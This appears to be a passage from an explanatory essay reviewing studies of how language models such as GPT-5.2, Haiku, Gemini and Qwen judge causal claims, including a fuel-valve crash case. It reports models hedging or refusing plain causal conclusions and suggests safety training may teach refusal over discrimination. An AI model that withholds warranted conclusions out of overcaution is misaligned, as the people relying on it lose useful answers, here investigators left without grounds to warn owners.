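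One of the examples raises a more basic doubt about whether GPT-5.2 hedges too much. Bob presses a red button and a machine beeps, and the model is asked whether the machine would have stayed silent if he hadn't pressed it. GPT-5.2 replied that this depends on whether anything else can trigger the beep. The paper presents that reply as a typical failure, yet it gives "conditional" as the correct answer for an almost identical story in which Alice presses a button and a light turns on. The evidence of too much hedging is therefore weak, though there is fairly strong evidence that Haiku rejected plain causal claims.

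The paper proposes that safety training may teach models to refuse instead of to discriminate, but acknowledges that it can't separate this effect from that of the original training text. Preference training could produce either fault, depending on which answers raters and reward models score highly. The tendency may also differ between developers. In Belem and colleagues' news-writing task, GPT-5.4 tended to lower the certainty of findings, while the Claude models tended to raise it.

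Underclaiming can do as much harm as overclaiming. In another case that Bi and colleagues used, a pilot switched to the left fuel tank, the engine stopped, and the aircraft came down in water. Somebody had added a valve to the left fuel line without a guard to prevent accidental use. Investigators found the valve switched on, and a test showed that fuel from the left tank could reach the engine only when the valve was off. The official report concluded that the valve had starved the engine of fuel.

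Gemini overstated many other cases, but it interpreted the test correctly here and reached a conclusion. The Qwen model trained on examples misinterpreted the test and reached no conclusion, partly because the fuel might have contained water, although its answer noted that the pilot had drained the tanks before the flight and seen none. The version trained further with rewards interpreted the test correctly but still described the valve's role as unproven. Investigators who accepted either Qwen answer would have had no firm reason to warn other owners about the unguarded valve.
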